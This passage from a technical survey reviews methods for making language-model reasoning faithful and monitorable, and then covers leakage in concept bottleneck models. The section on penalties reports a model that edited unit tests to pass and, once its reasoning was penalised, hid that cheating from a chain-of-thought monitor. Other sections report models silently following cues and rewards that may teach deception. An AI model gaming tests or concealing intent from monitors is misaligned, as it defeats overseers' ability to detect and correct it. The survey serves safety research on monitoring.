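Jia and colleagues [leave the reward unchanged](#training-updates-that-favour-the-path-through-the-reasoning) and alter only how the update uses it. Other researchers score the reasoning itself, rewarding text that has a useful property or penalising text that describes bad behaviour. Most of these methods aim at disclosure or detection, and few of the experiments test whether they make the answer depend more on the reasoning. Penalties are riskier than rewards because a model can drop the penalised text and continue the behaviour.

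### Preferring correct reasoning

*Making Reasoning Matter* (Paul, West and colleagues, 2024) describes FRODO, which trains one small model to write reasoning and another to answer from it. FRODO is one of the methods that Wang and colleagues compared with CASE. Its training texts came from GPT-3 and included, for each question P, correct reasoning C, which leads to the right answer A, and counterfactual reasoning C′, which leads to a different answer A′.

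The first model learns through direct preference optimisation, a method that trains on pairs of better and worse texts:

```
−ln σ( f(C,P) − f(C′,P) )
```

Here f is a score that rises as the model becomes more likely to write a text, and σ squeezes the difference into the range from 0 to 1. The loss shrinks as the model comes to favour the correct reasoning. The second model, which gives the answer, has three losses:

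```
Standard:        −ln p(A|P,C)
Counterfactual:  −ln p(A′|P,C′)
Ranking:         max( 0, 1 − [h(A|P,C) − h(A|P,C′)] )
```

The ranking loss reaches zero once the right answer's raw score h is at least 1 higher after correct reasoning than after counterfactual reasoning. (The published formula has the opposite sign, which would train the model to do the reverse and is presumably a misprint.) The counterfactual loss is the same as in CASE and discourages the model from ignoring the reasoning.

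However, P appears in every term, so the answering model reads the question alongside the reasoning and can rely on the question when the reasoning is vague. Splitting the work between two models therefore doesn't create a text bottleneck.

Compared with ordinary fine-tuning on the same kind of reasoning, FRODO raised the indirect effect of the reasoning in a three-billion-parameter model from 32.2 to 39.9 on StrategyQA and from 29.2 to 31.2 on QuaRel, another question set. Paul and colleagues measure this effect as the drop in accuracy when counterfactual reasoning replaces the correct reasoning, so a more accurate model can show a larger drop. FRODO also raised accuracy by 17 points on StrategyQA and 9 on QuaRel, which could explain much of the increase, so the answers' dependence on the reasoning grew modestly at best.

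### Rewarding dependence itself

Basu and Chakraborty propose Contrastive Step Reinforcement, which deletes a random step of the reasoning during training, then rewards the model if its answer changes and penalises it if it doesn't. They report 2.4 to 2.7 times less negative reward than with training for correctness alone, but the method optimises this same quantity. A model could earn the reward by giving a wrong answer whenever a step seems to be missing, without using the content of any step.

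*Why2Speak* (2026) tested a reward of this kind on models that decide whether to act or abstain. The reward did not measurably improve faithfulness over the untrained reasoning model or one rewarded only for accuracy. The paper suggests that a model can satisfy such a reward by depending on the presence of some reasoning, whatever its content. But the quantity the reward targeted did not improve either, so the models may have learned little from the reward. Repeating the accuracy-only training with three random seeds produced larger differences than changing the reward did, so results from a single training run call for caution.

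### Rewarding reasoning that predicts behaviour

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, score the reasoning by how well it helps a reader predict the model. A second model, the simulator, sees the question P, the reasoning C and the answer A, and predicts the first model's answer to an altered question P′. The score is 1 if the prediction matches the real answer A′, and 0 otherwise:

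```
F = 1[ g(P, C, A, P′) = A′ ]
```

Suppose the multiplication question offers 1,692 and 1,702 as options and the professor favours 1,702. The model picks 1,702, but picks 1,692 when the question is altered to remove the professor. If its reasoning never mentions the professor, the simulator will probably predict 1,702 for the altered question and be wrong. If the reasoning includes "I get 1,692, but I will defer to the professor", the simulator can predict 1,692. The score also discourages the model from falsely crediting the professor when it would have picked 1,702 anyway, because that would mislead the simulator.

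Each of up to six training rounds works as follows:

1. The model answers the original question and the altered one.
2. The simulator makes its prediction twice, once with the reasoning and once from the answer alone.
3. An untrained copy of the model rewrites any reasoning that led to a wrong prediction, so that it openly states the cue's influence. It has ten attempts to produce a version from which the simulator predicts correctly.
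4. The update makes successful reasoning more likely and unsuccessful reasoning less likely.

Leaving out a small constant, the loss in the last step is:

```
−R ln p(C⁺,A⁺|P) − 0.4 R ln( 1 − p(C⁻,A⁻|P) )
```

C⁺ is reasoning that passed and C⁻ is reasoning that failed. The weight R is 5 when access to the reasoning turned a wrong prediction into a right one, or the reverse.

The main experiments used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, and questions with two options. Six kinds of cue appeared in training and six more only in testing. Results are given as the G-mean, which is the square root of the share of influenced answers the simulator detects multiplied by the share of uninfluenced answers it correctly identifies. On four question sets covering logic, ethics and law, the G-mean rose by 31 to 48 points. On the logic set, SNLI, the simulator's detection rate for influenced answers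 rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. Predictions made from the answer alone hardly improved, so the gain came from the reasoning.

The training also carried over to new cues and subjects. On MMLU questions with unfamiliar cues, the G-mean of Qwen3-235B rose from 35% to 70%. A smaller OpenAI model trained only on MMLU improved from 25% to 72% on medical exam questions. Accuracy usually fell by no more than one or two points. On a set of science and engineering questions where reasoning helps a lot, it fell from 90.2% to 90.1%.

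Rewriting was much more efficient than reinforcement learning with the same score. It brought the G-mean to 78% in two hours, while reinforcement learning took more than ten. On unfamiliar cues, rewriting reached 81% and reinforcement learning levelled off near 67%. Reinforcement learning also lengthened the average trace from 137 words to 187, whereas rewriting barely changed its length. Rewriting probably works better because it supplies good examples, whereas a model that rarely acknowledges a cue gives reinforcement learning few to reward.

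### Where simulation training fails

The method worked poorly on cues that argue against an option, such as a code comment marking an answer as incorrect. For Qwen3-235B, the G-mean rose only from 53% to 57% on these cues, but from 34% to 72% on cues in favour of an option. The model fitted the training examples perfectly but generalised poorly to new questions.

Gains were also small when a language model wrote the altered questions, for example by changing "most" to "least". The simulator's accuracy rose by about 2 points on SNLI. On two of the other datasets, the improvement came from more predictable answers instead of better reasoning, and on MMLU accuracy fell slightly. One explanation is that the model can't tell which alterations its reasoning should address. When Hase and Potts put the cue only in the altered question, the model had to guess in advance which cue to discuss, and often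 chose the wrong one.

The weight R can also change the model's behaviour. Reasoning mostly affects a prediction when a cue has changed the answer, so a large weight favours examples in which the model follows cues. Hase and Potts found that weights above 5 can make the model follow cues more often, while lower weights can make it follow cues less often and still improve detection.

These results are strong evidence of better disclosure and detection for cues that resemble those in training, but not that the model's answers depend more on its reasoning, because the experiments did not edit the reasoning to see whether the answer changed. In one example, the trained model argued that eating a husband's doughnut was wrong, wrote that it would adjust its response to suit the user's opinion, and then answered that it was acceptable. The model may have taken its answer directly from the user's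 opinion, and the sentence about adjusting its response may only have reported this.

### Teaching models to admit to shortcuts

Turpin and colleagues also train on edited reasoning, in a method they call verbalisation fine-tuning. They start from what the model wrote without the cue, and have a stronger model make the smallest edits that acknowledge the cue and lead to the answer it suggests. Their main measure is the share of all responses that follow a cue without admitting it:

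```
undetected rate = (1 − acknowledgement rate) × (rate of following cues)
```

After reinforcement learning, models followed cues almost every time, with or without the fine-tuning, so [the large fall in undetected shortcuts](#training-updates-that-favour-the-path-through-the-reasoning) came entirely from models disclosing the cues more often. For three kinds of cue left out of both the fine-tuning and the reinforcement learning, the undetected rate was 15% with the fine-tuning and 63% without it.

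The disclosures became less informative as training continued. Before reinforcement learning, the model did not falsely claim to have been influenced in 97% of cases where an unfamiliar cue had not affected its answer. The average of this rate and the acknowledgement rate rose from 68% to 77%, then fell to 57% as the model began to admit influence almost every time. Early admissions often named both the suggested answer and the one the evidence favoured. Later ones were more like "I notice I have a hint that the correct answer is C", which alerts a monitor but doesn't reveal what the model would have answered without the hint.

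Turpin and colleagues note that the shortcuts in their experiments are simple enough for a model to use without any reasoning, so its answer need not depend on its written admission that it used one. They also warn that teaching a model to write about shortcuts could help it find complicated ones it would otherwise have missed.

Hase and Potts compared verbalisation fine-tuning with simulation training on MMLU. The first raised the G-mean by 5 points and the second raised it by 27. They did not include the reinforcement learning that follows verbalisation fine-tuning. In Turpin and colleagues' experiment, that step accounted for more than half of the rise in acknowledgement.

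### How much of the influence a monitor catches

Detection is hard to measure because a model might have given the suggested answer without the suggestion. Suppose a model answers 1,702 in 20% of runs without the professor's guess of 1,702 and in 50% of runs with it. When the guess is included, a monitor that reads the reasoning flags 70% of the runs that answer 1,702 as influenced by the guess. Some of those runs might have given the same answer anyway.

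Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, derive limits on causal recall, the share of answers truly caused by the cue that the monitor flags. Let p₀ and p₁ be the rates of the suggested answer without and with the cue, and T the share of those answers that the monitor flags when the cue is present. Then:

```
R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

max( 0, (T + R − 1)/R )  ≤  causal recall  ≤  min( 1, T/R )
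```

In the example, R is 0.6, so causal recall is between 50% and 100%. Out of 100 runs with the guess, 50 give 1,702, and the guess must have caused at least 30 of these. The monitor flags 35. If those include all of the other 20, the monitor has caught only 15 of the 30 that the guess caused. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, introduced a sensitivity measure that equals the upper limit, so it can be 100% even when the monitor misses half of the answers the guess caused.

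Fu and colleagues then trained three models, with 4 to 24 billion parameters, to describe what influenced them. Their data cover extra evidence, suggested answers, pressure to underperform and incentives to deceive. In the first recipe, a copy of the model writes reasoning with private guidance on how to explain the influence, and the model learns to write such reasoning without the guidance. In the second, a copy with the same guidance scores each token of the reasoning that the model writes itself, and the model adjusts its predictions towards those of the copy. The third uses reinforcement learning with these rewards:

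| Behaviour | Reasoning attributes it to the influence | Reasoning does not |
|---|---|---|
| Does what the influence encourages | +4 | −2 |
| Does not | −2 | 0 |

They scored each recipe on each model with three monitors, for 27 combinations. The score is an upper or lower limit on causal recall, multiplied by the share of unaffected answers that the monitor clears. It rose in all 27 combinations with the upper limit and in 26 with the lower. The largest gains came from reinforcement learning on Mistral Small, where the score rose from 46 to 76 with the upper limit and from 37 to 62 with the lower. One model gained only 0.01 points. They ran each recipe with a single training seed per model, so the smaller gains may be due to chance.

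The two limits can also give opposite results. On logic problems with suggested answers, one trained model gained 12 points when measured by the upper limit but lost 6 when measured by the lower.

When the influence encourages deception or deliberate mistakes, the reward table may teach the misconduct together with the admission, because an openly deceptive answer earns 4 points and an honest one earns nothing. The lower limit would then improve merely because the model followed the influence more often. If the model in the example answered 1,702 in 80% of runs with the guess, up from 50%, and the monitor still flagged 70% of those answers, the lower limit would rise from 50% to 60%.

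In a published example, a model must market an app that claims to protect privacy but collects user data. Before training, its reasoning rejected deception, but its answer still promoted the app's privacy. After each kind of training, the model still gave the deceptive answer, but its reasoning now gave pressure for downloads as the motive. All three monitors flagged the behaviour every time, up from almost never before training. Fu and colleagues state that higher scores do not establish greater faithfulness, and their tests do not measure whether answers depend on the reasoning.

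### Penalties can remove only the words

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues tried penalising a model on programming tasks whenever its reasoning described something bad. The model earned a reward if its program passed a set of tests, and it could edit the tests, although the prompt told it not to. The researchers counted a solution as cheating if it passed the edited tests but failed the original ones.

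With ordinary rewards, the model learned to cheat and wrote openly about doing so. GPT-4o eventually caught almost all of the cheating by reading only the reasoning. The researchers then trained a new model with a reward for passing the tests without triggering this monitor. The new model cheated less than the first and produced more genuine solutions, but it still cheated at a significant rate, and the monitor caught almost none of it. In its reasoning, the model discussed plausible repairs, but it then rewrote a test so that it would always pass.

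This happened because open cheating now received no reward, while silent cheating received as much as a genuine solution and could be much easier. OpenAI, where the researchers worked, described the effect on models in *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025): "it makes them hide their intent". A penalty on text directly discourages only the text. It reduces the behaviour itself only if the model can't continue it without writing the penalised words, or if honest work is easier to learn than concealment. Making reasoning necessary could therefore limit concealment, but the cheating here was simple enough to do without stating it.

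The penalty helped early in training. The penalised model solved more tasks than the ordinary one and cheated no more often, even when the researchers used the monitor to reject the ordinary model's suspicious solutions and request new ones. About a quarter of the way through training, the penalised model's cheating began to rise quickly. The researchers could detect this only because they had built tasks in which software could recognise the cheating. A developer without such a check would see fewer warnings from the monitor and might conclude that the model had improved.

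Baker and colleagues therefore suggest accepting a somewhat weaker or more expensive model, a trade-off they call the "monitorability tax", to leave its reasoning free of this pressure. Losing readable reasoning could make cheating much harder to catch. In a separate training run of a more advanced model, a monitor with access to the reasoning caught 95% of two common forms of cheating, while one with access to only actions and outputs caught 60%.

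Developers sometimes apply such pressure by accident. In some of OpenAI's training runs, the models that graded responses could read the reasoning. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis that this probably did little damage, and notes that Anthropic made the same mistake with Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that later models could partly inherit any misleading reasoning that results if developers use the affected models to start their training.

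### When optimising the reasoning is safe

When training rewards or penalises what the reasoning says, some models conceal their behaviour and others do not. Kaufmann, Lindner and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned, Orthogonal or In Conflict?*, explain the difference by splitting the reward into two parts. The output reward depends only on the result, so it shapes the computation the model does while reasoning. The text reward depends only on what the reasoning says. They assume the reasoning starts out transparent, and ask whether the same text can earn the text reward and still describe the computation that earns the output reward.

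| Relation between the rewards | Condition | Example of a text reward |
|---|---|---|
| In conflict | No text can do both | A penalty for mentioning cheating, when cheating passes the tests |
| Orthogonal | Some text can do both | A reward for writing in capital letters |
| Aligned | Text that earns the text reward also leads the model to better results | A penalty for faulty steps in a derivation |

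By this account, the [KL penalty in the text bottleneck](#making-the-model-answer-from-its-visible-reasoning-alone) is probably orthogonal, since ordinary prose can describe a calculation.

The researchers tested the account on two tasks, inserting backdoors into code and tracking a series of coin flips. Monitoring became much less effective when the rewards conflicted, but remained effective when they were orthogonal or aligned. In the coin task, even a penalty on length could cause a conflict by pushing the model towards abbreviations that a monitor could no longer interpret. Conflicting rewards were also harder to optimise, which may be why some earlier experiments found no concealment.

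The penalty in Baker and colleagues' experiment fits the first row, although the two rewards conflict only when the model can't find a genuine solution or finds cheating easier. A genuine solution passes the tests and involves no cheating to hide. This may explain why the penalty helped at first. Whether two rewards conflict therefore depends partly on what the model can do, and can change during training.

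Optimising the reasoning helped in simulation training. Suppose a model earns one reward for giving the professor's answer and another for reasoning from which a simulator can predict its behaviour. "I get 1,692, but I will defer to the professor" earns both, so the rewards are at least orthogonal. The account correctly predicts that this training will not cause concealment, but it doesn't predict the large improvement. It describes how transparent reasoning can deteriorate, but the models that Hase and Potts trained did not reveal the influence of most cues to begin with. The account also fits the reward table of Fu and colleagues poorly, because each reward in the table depends on the combination of answer and reasoning.

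The main practical difficulty is that a developer has to know which computations will earn the output reward. A developer who didn't realise that a model could edit its own tests would see no conflict between the output reward and a penalty for talk of cheating, since an honest solution would satisfy both.

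## How concept bottlenecks leak, and what sealing them costs

Rewards can improve what a model's reasoning discloses, but other information may still reach the answer. Researchers have measured a similar problem for years in concept bottleneck models, which first predict named, human-readable concepts and then predict a label from them. The label is supposed to depend only on the concepts, but extra information often reaches it, either through the concept scores or around them. Researchers can estimate how much gets through because annotators supply the correct value of every concept. This is harder for [a language model's reasoning text and cached states](#checking-enforced-reasoning-for-hidden-channels).

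### Predicting concepts before labels

Many of these studies use CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species with annotations such as "has black wings" and "has a hooked beak". A concept bottleneck model has two parts. The concept encoder g takes a photograph x and produces a score ĉ for each concept. The label predictor f predicts the species y from these scores alone. The predictor is often a single linear layer, so a user can see how much each concept contributed to the prediction.

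Users can also correct the concept scores, which researchers call intervening. If the model scores "has black wings" at 0.2 and a birdwatcher can see that the wings are black, the birdwatcher sets the score to 1 and the model predicts the species again. Researchers test a model by replacing more and more of its scores with the true values and checking whether its accuracy rises.

In 2020, Koh and colleagues described three ways to train such a model:

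```
Independent:  g minimises L_c(g(x), c);   f minimises L_y(f(c), y)
Sequential:   g minimises L_c(g(x), c);   then f minimises L_y(f(g(x)), y)
Joint:        g and f together minimise   λ · L_c(g(x), c) + L_y(f(g(x)), y)
```

Here c is the true concepts, L_c is the loss on the concepts and L_y is the loss on the label. With independent training, the label predictor is trained on the true concepts rather than the encoder's scores. With sequential training, it is trained on the scores of an already trained encoder. With joint training, errors in predicting the species also update the encoder, so its scores can change in ways that improve label prediction. The weight λ controls how much the concept loss counts. At λ = 0, the model is an ordinary classifier trained only on the label loss.

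The scores can also take different forms. A soft concept is a probability, such as 0.8, and a hard concept is that probability rounded to 0 or 1. Some models instead use logits, which have no upper or lower limit, or a vector for each concept.

### One bit hidden in correct scores

Leakage is the information that the scores carry about the label beyond what the true concepts carry. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, define it as

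```
I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)
```

Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024), in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, had used the same quantity a year earlier.

Suppose a set of photographs shows two equally common species, A and B, and half the birds of each species have black wings. Wing colour then reveals nothing about the species. An encoder gives these scores for "has black wings":

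| Black wings | Species | Soft score | Rounded score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | A | 0.9 | 1 |
| Present | B | 0.8 | 1 |
| Absent | A | 0.2 | 0 |
| Absent | B | 0.1 | 0 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the encoder identifies wing colour correctly every time, but its soft score also reveals the species. Knowing only the true concept leaves one bit of uncertainty about the species, and knowing the score as well leaves none, so the leakage is one bit. Rounding makes the score identical to the true concept, which removes the leakage. It also lowers the best possible accuracy on species from 100% to 50%, because wing colour carries no information about the species.

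Correcting the concepts does the same damage as rounding them. If a birdwatcher confirms that the wings are black by changing 0.8 to 1, the change adds no new information about the wings and erases the model's only information about the species.

The label predictor determines how much of the leaked bit a model can use. The scores for the two species alternate, so a predictor with a single cut-off gets at most 75% of the birds right, while a more flexible one can get them all right.

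Rounding is not enough if getting concepts wrong can lower the encoder's training loss. A jointly trained encoder with a small λ could give every bird of species A a rounded score of 1 and every bird of species B a score of 0. The score would then be wrong about the wings half the time and would again leak one bit. This error can be hard to notice in a model with many concepts. Most studies of CUB use 112 concepts, and a model that gets 111 of them right and misuses one in this way still has an average concept accuracy of 99.6%. Makonnen and colleagues note that Mahinpei and colleagues found leakage through hard concepts in 2021, though less than through soft ones.

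### Early demonstrations

In 2021, Margeloiu and colleagues examined saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that most affect a prediction. They found that an encoder could predict a concept accurately while relying on parts of the image that don't show it. They also found leakage in jointly trained models.

Mahinpei and colleagues then showed that sequential training leaks too. Their model classified handwritten digits as odd or even using only two concepts, "is a 3" and "is a 4". They removed every 3 and 4 from the data, so both concepts were always absent. The model should have done no better than chance, but it was right about 69% of the time.

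Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, repeated the experiment and got 67.3% accuracy with soft concepts and 50.5% with hard ones. The encoder had never received the odd-or-even labels, so training can't have pushed it to encode them. Lockhart and colleagues explain that a soft score reflects how far an image lies from the boundary between "present" and "absent", and images with different labels can lie at different distances. They built a simple dataset of four clusters whose scores follow the same alternating pattern as those of the two bird species. Soft scores predicted the label with 85.6% accuracy, and rounded scores with 49.5%.

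### Measuring leakage

Makonnen and colleagues estimate I(y; ĉ | c) by training one classifier to predict the label from the true concepts and another to predict it from both the true concepts and the scores. The estimated leakage is the first classifier's average loss minus the second's. For the two bird species, the first classifier would have a loss of one bit and the second a loss of zero.

Classifiers are imperfect, so each loss overstates the uncertainty by an unknown amount, and the difference between losses can be too high or too low. Some of Makonnen and colleagues' estimates were negative, although true leakage cannot be. XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees, gave the most reliable estimates. The tests used only synthetic data.

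Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure leakage from the label and leakage between concepts separately:

```
Concept-to-label:    max( 0, [ I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y) ] / H(y) )

Concept-to-concept:  max( 0, I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ)/√(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ)/√(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ)) )
```

Concept-to-label leakage is averaged over all concepts, and concept-to-concept leakage over all pairs of concepts. In the bird example, concept-to-label leakage is 1 with soft scores and 0 with rounded ones. Concept-to-concept leakage occurs when, say, the score for black wings also reveals the shape of the beak. This can help the label predictor choose the right label when the encoder gets the beak wrong.

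To validate the measures, Parisini and colleagues gave models the true value of every concept and recorded how far the models' accuracy fell below that of a label predictor trained on true concepts. Across eight datasets, this shortfall had a correlation of 0.49 to 0.84 with the measure of concept-to-label leakage, compared with −0.06 to 0.82 for an older measure. Ordinary accuracy scores don't always reveal leakage. Two models of coloured shapes both predicted every concept and label correctly, but when given the true concepts, one had no shortfall and the other had a shortfall of 67 percentage points.

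*If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) measures leakage differently. It ranks the concepts from least to most related to the label, then compares how well a simple classifier predicts the label from the first few true concepts and from the model's scores for those concepts. If the scores leak, the classifier does well with them even when the concepts should reveal little about the label. On a scale from 0 to 1, leakage in ordinary concept bottleneck models was 0.10 on CUB, 0.18 on coloured shapes and 0.41 on predicting gender from facial attributes. When a vision-language model annotated the face concepts instead of people, leakage reached 0.99.

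These last two methods compare totals, so they can miss cases where a score loses one kind of information but gains another. Suppose a score loses one bit about its own concept and gains one bit about another feature that also helps identify the species. The total is unchanged, so concept-to-label leakage is zero, although I(y; ĉ | c) is one bit. Something similar may have happened in Debole and colleagues' results on CUB. One model with machine-made annotations identified species almost as well as the ordinary model, despite far less accurate concepts, and had a leakage score of only 0.01. CUB's true concepts identify the species almost perfectly, so the scores can carry hardly any more information about the species than the true concepts do.

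### Which designs leak most

Parisini and colleagues found four main causes of leakage:

- Weak concept supervision. Leakage fell as λ rose, but only to a minimum above zero. When λ was very high, some models failed to learn the label properly, and in others the leakage rose again.
- Scores that can hold more than the annotations. The annotations are yes or no, whereas a probability can take any value from 0 to 1 and a logit any value at all. Logits leaked more than probabilities, even at the best λ.
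- Missing concepts. Removing some of the concepts increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons.
- A label predictor that is too simple. When the label depended on combinations of concepts that a linear layer could not represent, leakage rose in seven of nine comparisons.

The last cause is awkward because designers choose linear predictors to make models easier to understand. But the encoder can make up for a linear predictor's limits by doing some of the predictor's work in advance and hiding the results in the scores.

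Concept embedding models leak by design. For each concept, the encoder produces one vector for "present", another for "absent" and a probability p. The label predictor reads the mixture p · (present vector) + (1 − p) · (absent vector). Training supervises only the probability, so the vectors can carry almost anything else about the image. Parisini and colleagues cite an earlier result that removing up to 90% of CUB's concepts hardly affected these models' accuracy. They also found that stronger supervision, which reduces leakage in ordinary models, increased the information each vector carried about other concepts.

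*Measuring What Matters* (2026) applies Parisini and colleagues' two measures to four architectures, with one training run each:

| Architecture | Concept-to-label leakage | Concept-to-concept leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary concept bottleneck | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| Concept embedding model | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| Probabilistic concept bottleneck | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| Energy-based concept bottleneck (ECBM) | 0.002 | 0.000 |

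The ECBM's leakage score is near zero, meaning its concepts contain almost no extra information, because it predicts the label from the image instead of from those concepts. A leakage score is therefore informative only for a model that predicts the label from its concepts alone.

### What the remedies do to accuracy

Ragkousis and Parbhoo compared the training methods on three tasks. The first was recognising handwritten digits from shape measurements, such as thickness and slant, each sorted into three ranges. The second was naming CUB species from 45 of the 112 concepts, and the third was predicting whether intensive care patients would survive. The table shows label accuracy when the predictor is a neural network designed to produce logical rules.

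| Training | Digits | Birds | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard concepts | 46.3% | 56.1% | 82.7% |
| Independent, soft concepts | 45.1% | 53.7% | 82.6% |
| Sequential | 52.3% | 65.2% | 83.3% |
| Joint, λ = 100 | 56.1% | 64.1% | 82.9% |
| Joint, λ = 0.1 | 98.2% | 72.3% | 83.7% |
| No bottleneck | 100.0% | 84.4% | 92.7% |

The effect of leakage is most obvious on the digits. The jointly trained model with λ = 0.1 was more than twice as accurate as the hard model, although it predicted the concepts less accurately (83% compared with 90%). Most of that advantage must come from information that the shape measurements don't contain. On birds, hard concepts lowered accuracy by 9 percentage points compared with sequential training and by 16 compared with the leakiest joint model. In intensive care, they lowered it by only about one point, because even the leaky models recovered little of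 the accuracy lost to the bottleneck.

Independent training leaves extra information in the soft scores, but the label predictor can't learn to use it. The predictor also doesn't learn to handle the encoder's mistakes. On bird photographs, the encoder got 94.8% of concepts right, so it got an average of more than two of the 45 wrong per photograph.

Rounding also discards useful information, since a score of 0.55 indicates that a concept is doubtful. Lockhart and colleagues try to keep this information without the leakage. They run the encoder many times with random units switched off, round each result, and average the rounded values. On a dataset where one label always goes with an ambiguous concept, this raised accuracy from 51.9% with plain rounding to 95.2%. On the four clusters, where nothing useful should get through, accuracy stayed at 49.7%. But the formal definition still counts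 the extra accuracy on the ambiguous dataset as leakage, because the true concepts do not provide it, so the definition doesn't distinguish real uncertainty from a hidden code.

#### Confining leakage with decision trees

Ragkousis and Parbhoo allow leakage only where the concepts are not informative enough. They first train a decision tree that sorts the birds by yes-or-no questions about the true concepts. Some final groups still contain several species. For each of these, the method tries to grow a further tree from the soft scores of the concepts on that branch. Both trees have the same minimum group size, so any new split has to use information that the yes-or-no values lack.

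The leakage from each new split is the amount by which it reduces uncertainty. A group with two equally common species has one bit of uncertainty. If a soft score splits it into two equal halves, each made up of 90% a different species, the remaining uncertainty is 0.47 bits, so the split leaks 0.53 bits.

In one case, the hard concepts could not separate red-bellied from red-headed woodpeckers. The added split tested whether the probability of a solid breast pattern was below 70%. A user can inspect this rule and decide whether to trust it. But confining leakage also limits how much it improves accuracy. On birds, the hard tree was 46.5% accurate, the tree with confined leakage 47.4%, and a tree that used soft scores throughout 55.6%.

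#### Giving extra information its own route

A side channel gives the label predictor information that the concepts lack. In 2022, Havasi and colleagues combined one with hard concepts, so that the model would not need to encode extra information in the concept scores. Debot and Marra (2025) report in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* that models with side channels often match the accuracy of ordinary classifiers, whatever the set of concepts. However, the label predictor may come to rely on the side channel instead of the concepts.

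Debot and Marra measure this reliance by running the model in two modes. If z is the content of the side channel, the modes are:

```
Default:     p(y|x) = Σ p(c|x) · p(z|x) · p(y|c,z)
Bottleneck:  p(y|x) = Σ p(c|x) · p(z)   · p(y|c,z)
```

Both sums run over all values of c and z. In bottleneck mode, the side channel has the same distribution for every image, so it carries no information about any particular image. The Sidechannel Independence Score is the share of images for which both modes give the same answer. In Debot and Marra's example, the score is 60% on 1,000 test images, and they say this is within two percentage points of the true value with 95% confidence. The inequality they cite gives a margin of about 4.3 points, so small differences between models' scores may be sampling error.

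Side-channel models trained only for accuracy relied heavily on their side channels. Adding a penalty for disagreement between predictions made with and without the side channel made the models use their concepts more and respond better to corrections. The penalty moves a model back towards a sealed bottleneck, so it reduces accuracy where important concepts are missing.

A predictor may still need the side channel even when the set of concepts is complete. Suppose the label is "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is present. The concepts determine the label, but a linear predictor can't compute this rule from them, so it needs the side channel to get the label right. The independence score also doesn't measure leakage inside the concept scores. The encoder for the two bird species has no side channel, so it would score 100% even though it leaks a full bit.

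### The case for allowing leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that researchers should control leakage instead of trying to eliminate it, mainly because real sets of concepts are almost always incomplete. Annotation is expensive, and nobody can list in advance every concept that a future task will need. If nobody has annotated "has scales", a model restricted to the annotated concepts will struggle to recognise reptiles. Automatic methods of finding concepts have not solved this, since models built on them still tend to perform worse than ordinary networks. The missing information has to reach the label predictor somehow, or the model will be too inaccurate to use.

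Espinosa Zarlenga divides the model's representation into the part that a correction changes and a remainder, r, and calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. The first, sufficiency, is that the remainder contains all the information about the label y that the input x provides beyond the concepts c, or I(y; r | c) ≈ I(y; x | c). This is a different sense of the word from the sufficiency of reasoning. The second, localisation, is that each concept's own information about the label stays in the part that a correction changes.

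To encourage benign leakage, the paper adds a loss L_int to training, which is the loss on the label after every concept has taken its true value. With a flexible enough predictor, the lowest loss it can reach is

```
H(y | c, r) = H(y | c) − I(y; r | c)
```

Training can't change H(y|c), so it can lower this minimum only by putting more of the missing information into the remainder. The loss doesn't directly enforce localisation, but Espinosa Zarlenga argues that localisation tends to follow because training is biased towards simple solutions, and reading a concept from where the correction will appear is simpler than storing a second copy elsewhere.

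The main experiment uses a version of CUB with only 22 concepts. It compares a model with 500 side-channel units, trained under L_int, against the minimal-leakage baseline, an independently trained model with soft concepts.

| | Independent model | Leaky model with L_int |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on species | 47.6% | 73.3% |
| Concept quality (AUROC) | 93.9% | 93.7% |
| Top five weights shared with an independent model | 4.45 of 5 | 4.31 of 5 |

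The last row compares which inputs count most towards each species. With L_int, the leaky model agreed with the independent one almost as closely as two independent models from different training runs agreed with each other. Without L_int, it shared only 2.01 of its top five inputs with the independent model. The accuracy of the model trained with L_int also rose as true concepts replaced its own, and ended above the independent model's accuracy with every concept corrected. The results were similar on several other datasets, and adding L_int to a concept embedding model lengthened training by only about 10%.

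Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that the usual measures give no reason to call the leaky model less interpretable. A partial explanation of an accurate model is still useful, and a sealed model with missing concepts can't fully explain the task either.

Missing concepts account for only part of the large accuracy gap. Parisini and colleagues trained a label predictor on the true values of 22 CUB concepts, and it reached 83.6% accuracy in classifying species. So the 47.6% also reflects encoder errors and the limits of a linear predictor. A better encoder and a better predictor could close part of the gap without leakage.

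The comparison of weights also offers limited reassurance because it covers only the five largest weights for each species. The leaky model's 500 side-channel units could each have a small weight and still have a large combined effect, and the model's extra accuracy suggests that they do.

The 22 concepts can't fully explain what makes a bird one species instead of another, whichever model uses them. But the independent model's concept scores fully determine its answer, so a user can trace every mistake to them. In the leaky model, an unknown share of each answer comes from unnamed units.

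### Safety, shortcuts and harmful corrections

Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from biopsy images, using concepts such as how aggressive the tumour looks under a microscope. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the concepts covers. The model might learn to encode signs of spread in its score for aggressiveness. A doctor who corrected that score would then unknowingly change the information about spread that the model uses, and the recommendation could change for a reason unrelated to the correction.

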